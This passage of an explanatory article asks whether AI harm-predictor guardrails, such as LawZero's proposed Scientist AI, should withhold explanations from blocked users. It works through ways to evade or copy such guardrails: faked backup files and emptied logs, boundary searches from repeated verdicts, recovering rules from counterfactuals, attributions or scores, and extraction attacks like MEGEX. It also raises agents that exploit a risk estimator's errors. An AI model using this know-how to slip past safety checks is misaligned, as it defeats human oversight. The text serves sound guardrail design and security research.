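# Withholding explanations from users of AI harm predictors to prevent gaming

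## What a harm predictor is and what it could tell its users

A harm predictor is an AI system that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, without acting itself. Its main use is in a guardrail, a check that blocks an action when the estimated probability exceeds a set threshold. A person may propose the action, such as an employee who wants to run a script on a company's database, or an AI agent may, which is a program that carries out tasks on its own. Either way, the user learns that the plan failed the check and will usually want to know why.

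The people who run the guardrail may prefer not to say why a script failed. Telling an employee that it failed because the database has no recent backup lets them make one, but the same explanation would show an employee who wants to wreck the database what the guardrail looks for. Similar worries are common outside AI safety. According to *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020), which presents an economic model of firms and their customers, most firms keep their decision algorithms opaque and cite gaming by users as the reason.

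### From a proposed action to a verdict

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, have made a detailed proposal for a harm predictor. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes a guardrail that answers one question, "is this proposed action from the AI agent likely to cause harm?" If the answer is yes, the action is rejected. The governments of Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million in September 2026, as reported in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

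Nobody knows the true probability that an action will cause harm, so the predictor has to consider many theories of the world at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) describes how it can do this. In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Each theory has a weight, its posterior probability, which is proportional to its plausibility before seeing the data multiplied by how well it predicted the data. Each theory also gives its own probability that the proposed action will cause harm. The simplest guardrail takes the weighted average of these probabilities. A more cautious one excludes the implausible theories, takes the highest probability of harm among the rest, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds the threshold.

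Suppose three theories with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 put the probability of harm at 0.01, 0.15 and 0.40, and the threshold is 0.10. The weighted average is 0.091, so the action passes. The cautious rule drops a theory only if its weight is less than a chosen fraction of the combined weight of that theory and all more likely ones. With that fraction at 0.2, the rule drops the third theory (0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1.0) and keeps the second (0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9). The guardrail then uses 0.15, the higher of the two remaining probabilities, and blocks the action. The paper proves that if the fraction is small enough relative to the true theory's initial weight, the cautious figure will with high probability be at least as large as the true probability of harm.

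Caution of this sort produces false alarms. In the paper's toy experiment, a simulated agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and too large a reward counted as an explosion. When the rule kept nearly every theory, it rejected almost all actions, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. When the rule kept only the leading theories, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Judging each action separately caused a second problem, because risk accumulates. Even with a threshold of 0.1, an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of causing harm, has a 93% chance of causing it at least once.

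If a cautious guardrail blocks many harmless plans, many of the people who ask for a reason will have done nothing wrong. A malicious user who can divide a plan into small steps may get it through without seeing any explanation. The users who study the guardrail's answers may also include AI agents. One open problem that Bengio and colleagues list at the end of the oracle paper is that an agent might learn where the risk estimator goes wrong and propose actions that exploit its errors.

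LawZero calls the larger system Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, described it as an AI that learns to explain what it observes and has no goals of its own. As a guardrail for another AI it would work in three steps:

1. It collects the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, since a rule such as "do not damage customer data" can mean several things.
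2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. It rejects the action if that probability is above the threshold.

The same proposal makes explanation a core safety requirement. People should be able to understand why the system reached a decision, and a user should be able to ask for more detail on any part of a summary justification. Taken at face value, this requirement is nearly the opposite of withholding explanations, but an explanation can go to the engineers who audit a guardrail without going to the person whose action it blocked. Only disclosure to that person raises the problem of evasion.

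In July 2026, LawZero published a formal safety case for the predictor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It treats releasing an answer as an action with consequences. The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system gives its answer with the probability if it gives none. It converts both to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more. For example, an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.70. The rule covers numerical predictions, but one could apply the same test to an explanation.

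The safety case itself concerns a different danger, that the predictor might acquire hidden goals. Its central theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training target about equally well, and the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The authors expect both to be small. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way over many queries, and nothing in its training rewards this.

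A malicious user can exploit a predictor even if its errors are uncoordinated, because one mistake in the right place is enough and the user can search for it. Suppose an honest, well-calibrated predictor fails to see through one disguise in a hundred. Someone who tries a hundred unrelated disguises has a 63% chance of finding one that works. Bengio and colleagues place adversarial queries and human misuse outside the scope of the safety case, along with uncoordinated honest mistakes. LawZero's plain-language summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also says that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate human misuse. Bengio and colleagues do expect some protection from the way the system reads text. If a user says that a script is routine maintenance, the system records this as a claim somebody made and weighs it against other explanations. They leave the strength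 of that protection to future work.

### Five possible answers

In a harmless case, an employee at an online shop writes a script to delete the records of customers who have bought nothing for three years. The script would remove 40,000 records from the live database. The predictor estimates the probability of harm at 0.34, which is above the guardrail's threshold of 0.10, so the script does not run. The employee could receive any of five answers, listed here in rough order of detail, with invented figures.

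| Kind of answer | What the employee reads |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Blocked. |
| Score | Probability of harm 0.34; threshold 0.10. |
| Feature attribution | Average script 0.04; no backup in the past 24 hours +0.25; live database +0.04; number of records +0.03; employee's role −0.02. |
| Counterfactual explanation | With a backup from the past 24 hours, the script would have scored 0.09 and run. |
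| Written reason | The script permanently deletes 40,000 records and there is no recent copy. It also treats an empty purchase date as an old one, so it would delete customers who have just signed up. |

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it affected the verdict. In the example, the numbers add up to the score of 0.34. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have received a different verdict, so it comes closest to an instruction for changing the verdict. Written reasons vary the most in content of the five. One may contain more information than the other four combined or, if it is a stock phrase such as "violates data policy", hardly more than the verdict.

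A written reason may also have little to do with how the score was calculated. The Scientist AI design by Bengio and colleagues is meant to prevent this. A component called the Explainer proposes relevant statements, such as "the purchase date is empty for new customers". The predictor estimates how probable those statements are and uses them to reach its answer. The system can then return the statements with the score to show its reasoning. In the nearer term, Bengio and colleagues suggested adapting existing language models as guardrails and training them to give short explanations. This would offer weaker assurance that the explanations reflect how the score was calculated.

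Some details that help an honest user would not help someone get past the check. The employee would most want to hear about the mistake with empty dates, because nobody had noticed that fault in the script. Knowing about it would help a saboteur little, whereas the line about the backup would help more.

### Gaming and genuine improvement

Gaming means changing the input so that the verdict improves but the real harm does not fall. If the user instead changes the plan and the verdict improves because the real harm falls, that is genuine improvement. The same explanation can lead to either. The honest employee reads that the script would run if there were a recent backup and makes one, so the shop can now restore anything the script deletes by mistake. A saboteur who reads the same message creates an empty file with the name and date of a backup and resubmits the script. If the predictor only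 looks for a file with the right name and date, both scripts score 0.09 and both run.

What the shop needs is the ability to restore its data, which directly affects how much harm the deletion does. The file with today's date is a proxy, a feature that correlates with harm, or here with its absence, but does not cause it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, made the distinction precise. They separate the outcome that matters, Y, from the prediction of it, Ŷ. A change counts as improvement if it makes both better, and as gaming if it moves the prediction and leaves the outcome alone. For a whole population, the improvement that a decision rule f brings about is

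I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where E stands for the average. If the figure is above zero, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. (For a harm predictor, a better outcome is less harm.)

Miller and colleagues use the example of a company that scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source software. Contributing may make people better engineers, in which case applicants who contribute more in response to the rule become more skilled. Or good engineers may simply tend to contribute, in which case the extra contributions raise only the applicants' scores. Past data on applicants may look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reward improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which, a notoriously difficult problem in statistics. The designers of a harm predictor therefore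 cannot simply decide to use causes and leave out proxies.

A predictor built on proxies does not always invite gaming. In another example from the same paper, the score depends only on a proxy, yet people improve because changing the cause and the proxy together is easier than changing the proxy alone. Backups may well be like this. For most employees, running the backup program is easier than forging a recent backup file. The saboteur won't run it, since a working backup would defeat the purpose. Whether an explanation leads to repair or disguise therefore depends on who reads it and how hard each response is.

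Honest people may also cut corners. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can choose between an easy manipulation that may fail and a harder improvement that is certain to work. In the model, those near the threshold choose the manipulation. An employee whose script scores 0.12 against a threshold of 0.10 might tick a box marked "backup completed", intending to run the backup later. A guardrail that reports scores shows such users how close they are to the threshold.

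Explanations can also help a malicious user by revealing what a plan lacks to be harmful. Suppose the guardrail approves the saboteur's script and comments that the risk is low because the shop keeps a nightly copy in another building. The saboteur now knows which copy to destroy first. The guardrail made no error, since the script really was low in risk. The danger lies in what the saboteur learned, as it would if the information had come from a manual. The concern here is with explanations that help a harmful plan win approval, and what dangerous information an AI system should give out is a separate question.

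### The argument for withholding

The case for keeping explanations from users rests on five premises, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. *Explanations reveal the rule.* Mathematics can settle how much a given kind of answer reveals about a given kind of predictor, and machine-learning experiments that try to copy a model from its explanations show how much an attacker can recover in practice. The premise holds to very different degrees for a bare verdict and for a list of weights.

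2. *Users can act on what they learn.* The evidence comes mostly from field studies of people who found out how somebody was scoring them, and from attacks on working AI safeguards. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. They ask how tightly the proxies follow the factors that ought to decide the matter, how easily people can alter the proxies, and whether the alterations lead to mistaken decisions. The employee can forge a backup file but cannot easily change how many inactive customers the shop has.

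3. *Acting on it does not reduce harm.* This is a question about causes, and the answer depends on how the predictor works and what it advises. Research on algorithmic recourse, the study of advice to people whom an algorithm has turned down, supports the premise where the advice is careless. Some changes win acceptance and improve nothing, and to recommend them, in the words of König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, is "to recommend fooling the predictor". Better advice weakens the premise. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) reports, from theory and experiments, that recourse built on causes substantially reduces the incentive to game. Neither result covers a saboteur who wants the harm itself, because the people in these studies want only a better decision.

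4. *Silence prevents this.* Game theory, copying experiments and the record of current safeguards all bear on this premise. A user who gets no reason can still change one thing, submit the plan again and see what happens. The employee who adds a backup and watches the script go through has learned what the counterfactual explanation would have disclosed. Silence has to make evasion appreciably slower, costlier or easier to detect, or it achieves nothing.

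5. *The cost of silence is acceptable.* Here the evidence includes the rate of false alarms, the harm that people suffer from blocks they cannot understand, and court cases over hidden decisions, some of which turn on a right to an explanation. Secrecy can also protect the people who run the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) warn that decision-makers may use opacity to obscure bias or inefficiency, and propose a test for when the law should require disclosure in spite of concerns about gaming. Even the release rule in LawZero's safety case assumes that silence is the conservative choice. Bengio and colleagues note that where withholding an answer carries risks of its own, the threshold needs a separate analysis.

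The third premise seems the most doubtful as a general claim. It is plainly true of saboteurs and plainly false of most people who go and make the backup, so everything depends on the mixture of users and on what is at stake. Simple accounting makes this visible. Let m be the share of blocked plans that come from malicious users, g the amount by which an explanation raises such a user's chance of getting through, D the damage if that happens, and B the value of the explanation to an honest user. Withholding pays when

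m × g × D > (1 − m) × B.

The first four premises are reasons to think g is well above zero. The fifth is that the left side is greater than the right. Suppose one blocked plan in a thousand is malicious, an explanation raises its chance of success by five percentage points, and an explanation saves an honest user $100 worth of work. If the damage would be $1 million, an explanation costs $50 in expected harm per blocked plan and saves about $100, so the shop should explain. If the damage would be $1 billion, the expected harm is $50,000 and the shop should withhold explanations, provided that withholding them would stop some malicious users.

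## How much of a predictor each kind of answer reveals

The strongest version of the claim that explanations reveal the rule is that they give the user a gradient, the direction of change in the input that moves the score fastest. This is true for the simplest predictors, and one answer can be enough to predict every verdict the guardrail will give. For large predictors that read text, a gradient describes only how the score responds to small changes in one plan, and some popular kinds of explanation do not show even that.

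### A linear score

A linear predictor describes a plan as a list x of d numbers, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The score is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and the guardrail blocks the plan if the score exceeds a threshold t. The gradient of this score is the list of weights w, which is the same for every plan. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that a user who sees one gradient therefore has the whole scoring rule.

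A counterfactual explanation reveals the weights too, with one subtraction. Let x be the blocked plan. To win approval, the user must lower its score by w·x − t. A step of a given length s lowers the score most if it goes directly against w, and it then lowers the score by s||w||, where ||w|| is the length of w. The shortest step to the decision boundary therefore has length (w·x − t)/||w||, and the nearest counterfactual is

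x' = x − ((w·x − t)/||w||²) w.

The user knows both x and x', and the difference v = x − x' is a multiple of w. Since x' lies on the boundary, the boundary consists of all plans z for which v·z = v·x'. The user still doesn't know the scale of the scores, but it has no effect on verdicts. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a benign use of the same fact. An outside auditor who suspects that a lender's linear model relies on applicants' postcodes can ask for a single counterfactual and check whether the postcode changed.

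Suppose the online shop's predictor gives a deletion script the score 3c + 4p, and the guardrail blocks scripts that score above 15. The feature c is the number of records the script would delete, in tens of thousands, and deleting records is a cause of harm. The feature p is the number of warnings in the log of the script's test run, in hundreds. It is a proxy, because a user can delete lines from the log without changing what the script does. A script that would delete 50,000 records and has 300 warnings in its log has (c, p) = (5, 3) and scores 27. The shop could suggest three different ways of bringing that score down to 15.

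The nearest counterfactual is (3.56, 1.08), a change of (1.44, 1.92). This change is proportional to the weights (3, 4), and the calculation above uses it to recover the exact boundary, 3c + 4p = 15. A user who follows the suggestion deletes 14,400 fewer records, which is a real improvement, although 64% of the drop in the score comes from the log. A saboteur would instead work out the boundary and see that an empty log is enough.

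If the shop prefers suggestions that change only one thing, the smallest such change leads to (5, 0), the same script with an empty log. Following this suggestion only games the predictor, since all 50,000 records still go. (5, 0) reveals much less about the boundary than (3.56, 1.08) does. The user learns one point on the boundary and that a unit of p counts for at least as much as a unit of c, which leaves infinitely many possible boundaries.

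The suggestion to change only the cause leads to (1, 3), a script that deletes 10,000 records and leaves the log as it was. A user who follows it genuinely improves the script. This suggestion also reveals only one point on the boundary. A saboteur who sees nothing else cannot calculate whether emptying the log would work, but can empty it and resubmit. A user who obtains both single-feature suggestions can work out the whole rule, because two points determine a line.

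So how much an answer reveals about the predictor is a poor guide to how much it helps someone evade the predictor. The suggestion (5, 0) reveals the least yet helps a saboteur most, and (1, 3) reveals about as little but helps the shop most.

How much a counterfactual discloses depends on the distance measure used to find it. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that one counterfactual is enough to determine a linear boundary whenever the distance measure is differentiable, as ordinary straight-line distance is. A measure that adds up the sizes of the changes to each feature has corners, and under it there is always a closest counterfactual that changes only one feature. For measures with corners, their method needs d + 1 counterfactuals, where d is the number of features.

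### Verdicts, scores and attributions

For a linear predictor with d features, the kinds of answer compare as follows. The attributions assume that the average script has (c, p) = (2, 1).

| Kind of answer | What the user learns about (5, 3) | Answers needed to fix the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Blocked | On the order of d log(1/ε), for an error of ε |
| Score | 27; threshold 15 | d + 1 |
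| Feature attribution | c +9; p +8 | 2, if the user also sees the score and threshold |
| Nearest counterfactual | (3.56, 1.08) would pass | 1 |
| Smallest single-feature change | (5, 0) would pass | At most d + 1 in most cases |

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes the method for verdicts. The user starts with one blocked plan and one approved plan, and changes the blocked plan's features one at a time to match the approved plan's until the verdict flips. They then close in on the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap. A similar search along each of the other features gives its weight relative to the first. In the shop's case, a user who starts with the blocked script at (5, 3) and an approved one at (0, 0) can locate two points on the boundary to within 0.01 by collecting 20 verdicts. Needing 20 verdicts rather than one is hardly a barrier unless somebody notices or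 limits the submissions.

Few evaders need to know the whole boundary anyway. Lowd and Meek assign each feature a cost per unit of change and define the evader's goal as the lowest-cost plan that passes. They show that for a linear score, this plan changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If c and p cost the same to change, that feature is p, because its ratio is 4 and c's is 3. If faking the log cost more than 4/3 as much per unit as deleting fewer records, even a user who cared only about approval would make the script safer by deleting fewer records. For the saboteur, deleting fewer records defeats the purpose, so c has a high cost and the saboteur would change p instead.

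Features that are either present or absent, such as a recent backup, make a full reconstruction much harder. Lowd and Meek prove that finding out whether such a feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Evasion is still feasible, because an evader can start from an approved plan that differs in many ways from the one they want, undo every unnecessary change, and replace pairs of changes with single ones where possible. When neither step works anymore, the plan has fewer than twice the minimum number of changes. Lowd and Meek tried this on spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used more than 250,000 features, but evaders who considered only 1,000 common English words did almost as well as those with a dictionary of 23,000.

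A guardrail that withholds explanations but displays the probability of harm protects the rule little better than one that explains its answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) examines logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. Each probability, converted back into log-odds, gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and a constant. A user therefore needs d + 1 suitably chosen queries, and no more, to recover them all. In the shop's example, where the user sees the raw score, the plans (5, 3), (4, 3) and (5, 2) score 27, 24 and 23. Subtracting the second and third scores from the first gives the weights, 3 and 4. If the guardrail rounded the displayed probability to two decimals, the equations would be inexact and the user would need more queries, but each rounded figure would still contain more information than a verdict.

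Feature attributions reveal a model's weights less directly than their format suggests. In a linear model, the usual attribution for a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and the average value. The script (5, 3) gets +9 for the records and +8 for the warnings, so a reader might conclude that the records are better to change, although a one-unit change in the warnings feature affects the score more. If the user resubmits with (4, 2), the attributions fall to +6 and +4. Each feature fell by one, so the drops of 3 and 4 are the weights. Two sets of attributions are enough to recover every weight, however many features there are, provided that every feature differs between the two plans.

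A truthful explanation can also reveal almost nothing. An anchor describes a set of plans that includes the blocked one, nearly all of which receive the same verdict, such as "scripts that delete live records without a backup". Yadav and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an auditor learns no more from anchors for a linear model than from the verdicts alone. The anchors in their experiments were usually more informative and significantly reduced the number of queries the auditor needed.

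### Networks and trees

Milli and colleagues extended the result about gradients to a small neural network with d inputs and h hidden units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of the inputs and returns that sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The network's score is a weighted sum of what the units return. Each unit switches on at a flat surface in the space of possible plans, and these surfaces divide the space into cells. The score is linear within a cell, so its gradient is constant there and changes only at a surface, by exactly the contribution of one unit.

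The algorithm draws a random line through the space and searches along it, by repeated halving, for the h places where the gradient changes. The size and direction of each jump give the weights of one hidden unit, except for their sign. Another 2h queries determine the signs. With high probability, the algorithm needs about h log h queries to produce a network that gives the same score as the original on every input. The number of queries does not depend on d.

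Without gradients, a user needs on the order of dh queries, even if each one returns the exact score. The network has dh + h parameters, and a gradient supplies d numbers at a time, while a score supplies one. With 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden units, and ignoring constant factors, the user needs a few hundred gradients or 50,000 scores. A bare verdict contains less information than a score, so a user who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" needs at least as many queries. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) consider this the clearest demonstration that hiding a model's parameters does little to protect them if its answers contain enough information.

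The theorem assumes that the user can submit any list of numbers and receives exact gradients. It also assumes that the network's hidden units have linearly independent weights, so there can be no more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues left open whether the theorem extends to networks with one more layer.

For decision trees, the key explanation is the counterfactual. A tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether the script deletes more than 10,000 records, so its boundary consists of flat pieces at fixed cut-offs. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents an algorithm that recovers such predictors exactly. It takes the plan in the middle of a region and asks for the nearest counterfactual inside that region. Wherever the two plans differ, the counterfactual's value marks a cut-off, so the algorithm splits the region there and repeats the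 process on each part. If a region contains no counterfactual, every plan in it gets the same verdict. The method also works on random forests, which combine many trees.

In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the number of cut-offs on each feature. With three features and four cut-offs on each, the product is 64, but with ten such features it is about a million. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other divide-and-conquer algorithm of this type can give a better guarantee when its query count is compared with that of an attacker who already knows the tree and only has to confirm it. The attack also requires a service that finds the nearest counterfactual within any region the user names, and the operator of an ordinary guardrail has little reason to offer one. If the service instead discloses the path that a plan took through the tree, Yadav and colleagues need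 a number of queries that grows only in proportion to the number of nodes.

### Curved boundaries and inexact counterfactuals

A curved boundary has no single set of weights to disclose. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the line from a plan to its nearest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. One counterfactual therefore reveals the flat surface that touches the boundary at that point, which approximates the boundary well nearby but may do so badly elsewhere. A user has to collect many such surfaces to copy the whole boundary.

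If the approved plans form a convex region, one without dents, the guaranteed upper limit on the error after n random queries shrinks like n^(−2/(d − 1)). With three features, doubling the queries halves this limit. Halving it takes about 1,000 times as many queries with 21 features, and about 10¹⁵ times as many with 101. The error in Dissanayake and Dutta's simulations fell faster than this, so the formula doesn't guarantee that a predictor with many features is hard to copy. It does show how quickly the one-query result weakens beyond linear models.

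Bengio and colleagues propose a cautious guardrail that uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory assigns. It might be easier to copy than most. If every theory were a linear score, a plan would pass only if all its scores were below the threshold, so the approved plans would form a convex region with flat sides. Each counterfactual would usually fully reveal one theory's boundary. Theories adequate for evaluating real plans would be far from linear, but the example shows that combining many theories does not in itself hide them.

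For networks built from the same kind of hidden units as Milli's, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the space into cells so small that the boundary is flat inside each. Suppose the boundary passes through k of these cells. Each of the k cells contains the nearest counterfactual for some share of plans, and v is the smallest of these shares. Then n random queries recover the boundary with probability at least 1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ. With k = 1,000 and v = 1/10,000, about 99,000 queries are enough for a 95% chance. A more convoluted boundary means a larger k and a smaller v, and nobody knows either number for a large predictor.

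These counts apply to an attacker who wants to copy the whole predictor. A saboteur with one script needs only one gap in the boundary near that script, and a single counterfactual may reveal it. So although the theorems show that a complete copy takes many queries, they are weak evidence that explaining a complicated predictor's answers is safe.

Real systems also tend to return counterfactuals that are not the nearest. Many methods go some way past the boundary so that the suggested plan passes with a margin. This gives little protection for linear models. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) also requests the counterfactual of the counterfactual, which lands equally far on the other side of the boundary. If the shop aims for scores of 13 and 17 instead of 15, the two answers are (3.32, 0.76) and (3.80, 1.40), and their midpoint is (3.56, 1.08), exactly on the boundary. Wang and colleagues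 say extending this proof to non-linear models "remains unsolved".

A guardrail can refuse to explain how to turn an approved plan into a blocked one, a request honest users seldom make. This stops the midpoint trick, but the line from the original plan to the suggested one is still parallel to the predictor's weights. A user can find where that line crosses the decision boundary by submitting a few plans along it and seeing which are blocked.

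### When the gradient misleads

For a complicated predictor, a list of feature attributions may contain no usable gradient. Two of the most common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are "complete", meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the plan's score and a baseline, such as the average score. When the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each attribution also depends only on that feature's effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no method of inferring from such attributions whether raising a feature will raise or lower the score is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

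An attribution need not reveal how a predictor would score a slightly different script. Suppose a predictor uses only the number of records a script deletes, and that the average script scores 0.04 while one that deletes 40,000 records scores 0.34. The attribution has to be +0.30, whatever score the predictor would give a script that deletes 41,000. Bilodeau and colleagues find that querying a model many times can work better than elaborate attribution methods. A blocked user can do the same, which suggests that attributions are less dangerous, and withholding them less useful.

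A true gradient is reliable for very small changes, but a user who wants to get a blocked plan approved usually needs a large one. Suppose the shop's predictor also treats an unusually short log as a sign of deleted entries, and its score is 3c + 8 + 4|p − 2|. As long as there are more than 200 warnings, this equals 3c + 4p. The script (5, 3) still scores 27 and the gradient is still (3, 4), so a saboteur who followed it would again empty the log. But that would now raise the score, because (5, 0) scores 31. No change to the log alone can bring the score below 23. A counterfactual would help an honest user here by giving the nearest approved plan, (2.33, 2), which mostly involves deleting fewer records.

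Many gradients also point to plans that nobody can carry out. The employee can't run 0.4 of a backup, for instance. The problem is worse for text, because a language model first converts words into long lists of numbers, and a small step in the best direction through those numbers may not correspond to any sentence. Lowd and Meek acknowledged a version of this problem in 2005, calling it an idealisation to assume that an adversary can construct any input the algorithm needs.

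If the predictor is a language model that explains itself in words, the explanation may not describe its boundary either. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested this by having models make a prediction and then name a change to the input that would have reversed it. For example, a model that had rated a patient as high risk might say what blood pressure would have made the risk low. Frontier models almost always named a change that reversed the prediction, but it was far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually suggested one too small to reverse the prediction.

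The geometry of nearest counterfactuals does not apply to such answers, so a single answer does not reveal the rule. A change that is larger than necessary but works still helps a saboteur, because it provides the approved plan that Lowd and Meek's search starts from. The saboteur can then undo parts of the change one by one and keep whatever harm the guardrail lets through. If the suggested change is too small, the attempt fails for both the saboteur and the honest employee.

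A written reason can help a saboteur evade a predictor even if it contains no weights or thresholds. Suppose a predictor uses 1,000 features of a script, and the saboteur could get the script approved by faking one particular feature. Trying the features one at a time would take about 500 submissions on average. If the predictor gives the lack of a recent backup as its reason for rejecting the script, and that is the feature the saboteur can fake, the saboteur needs only one submission after reading the reason.

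## Experiments that copy models from their explanations

The theorems describe attackers who receive exact answers to any input they choose. Since 2018, researchers have also tested how well an attacker can copy a working model in practice, an attack known as model extraction. They train a target model, let a simulated attacker query it a limited number of times, and train a copy on the answers. Then they run both models on new inputs. The share of inputs on which the models agree is the copy's fidelity. Some studies instead report the copy's accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer. Accuracy is a looser measure of copying because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes.

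The most complete account of this work is the September 2026 review by Oksuz and colleagues. In 13 of the studies it covers, researchers try to copy a model using its explanations, and in the other 12 they try to recover private data.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

A good copy does not prove that the explanations helped, because the attacker might have done as well with predictions alone. Oksuz and colleagues therefore propose to measure marginal leakage, an attacker's success with the explanation minus the same attacker's success without it:

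Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

Here M is a measure of success such as fidelity, A is the attacker, o is the model's ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knew, and Q is the number of queries. If 500 queries produce a copy with 90% fidelity with explanations and 84% without them, the marginal leakage is six percentage points. Leakage can also be measured as the number of queries that explanations save the attacker in reaching a fixed level of fidelity.

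Many of the studies also changed the attacker's method, starting data or type of copy when they added explanations, so their results do not isolate Δ. Oksuz and colleagues single out *Towards Explainable Model Extraction Attacks*, by Yan, Hou and colleagues (2022), as a cleaner study. It compares a copy trained only on the target's predictions with one trained on its feature attributions as well. The attributions raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on pictures of handwritten digits and 1.53 on pictures of clothing. On two harder collections of colour photographs, the gains reached 9.25 and 7.45 points. The easier tasks probably left less room for improvement.

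Even a matched comparison depends on what counts as a query. Some popular methods run the model many times on altered versions of the input to produce one attribution, so a single request returns a summary of many predictions. A gradient for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels also contains at least 784 numbers, so ten gradients provide a substantial amount of information.

### Gradients, raw and processed

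In the oldest of these experiments, from 2018, Milli and colleagues gave the attacker up to 10,000 unlabeled images. One copy learned to match only the target model's predictions, and another learned to match the target's gradients as well. Both copies had the same design as the target and used the same pool of images, so comparing them comes close to isolating what the gradients add.

For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. Copying a similar network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and the target accuracy was lower, at 75%.

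Milli and colleagues also tried copies that differed in design from their targets, since a real attacker may not know what kind of model they face. Gradients still reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of ten when VGG11 copied ResNet-18, but they helped very little when ResNet-18 copied VGG11. Gradients also partly made up for a lack of suitable data. When the attacker had no real images and sent random noise, ten gradients produced a copy that read digits with 84% accuracy, whereas 10,000 predictions produced one with 71% accuracy.

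MEGEX, an attack that Takayuki Miura and co-workers introduced in 2021, also starts without any images. A second network, the generator, produces images on which the target and the copy are likely to disagree. Training the generator requires the target's gradient, which an earlier attack estimated from large numbers of predictions and MEGEX takes from the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that, on the colour photographs, the earlier attack needed 20 million queries to produce a copy with 81% accuracy, and MEGEX needed 2.5 million. At one query per second, MEGEX would take 29 days instead of 231, but an operator has a good chance of noticing either attack.

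Services seldom return raw gradients, which are noisy and hard for people to read. SmoothGrad, one common remedy, averages the gradients of many slightly altered versions of the input. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022), in *MEGEX*, repeated the attack with these two kinds of explanation on three sets of images, and the results were much weaker:

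- On the colour photographs, 20 million queries produced copies with only about 40% to 60% accuracy. The earlier attack had reached 81% with the same number of queries and no explanations, so the attacker would have done better to ignore them.
- On pictures of clothing, SmoothGrad worked about as well as raw gradients, but so did predictions alone. Integrated Gradients did worse.
- On photographs of house numbers, every version worked about equally well, including a control in which the generator learned nothing and the attacker in effect sent random images. This result cannot show whether the explanations contributed anything.

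Miura and colleagues conclude that harder tasks require more accurate gradients. They suggest that making an explanation easier for people to read may remove information the attack needs. Milli and colleagues, however, found practically no difference between raw gradients and SmoothGrad. This is probably because the two attacks use gradients differently, so the same explanation can help one and not the other. Milli's attacker already had real images and used the gradients only as an extra target for the copy to match, so small errors mattered little. MEGEX uses the gradients to train its generator, and a poorly trained generator produces poor queries from then on.

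### Counterfactuals on census data

The first experiments in copying models from their counterfactual explanations used models for decisions about people. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained small neural networks on three public datasets. One network used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, another predicted reoffending in Florida, and the third predicted missed credit card payments in Taiwan. For each query, the attacker received the network's prediction and an example of a similar person who would have received the opposite prediction, then trained the copy on both.

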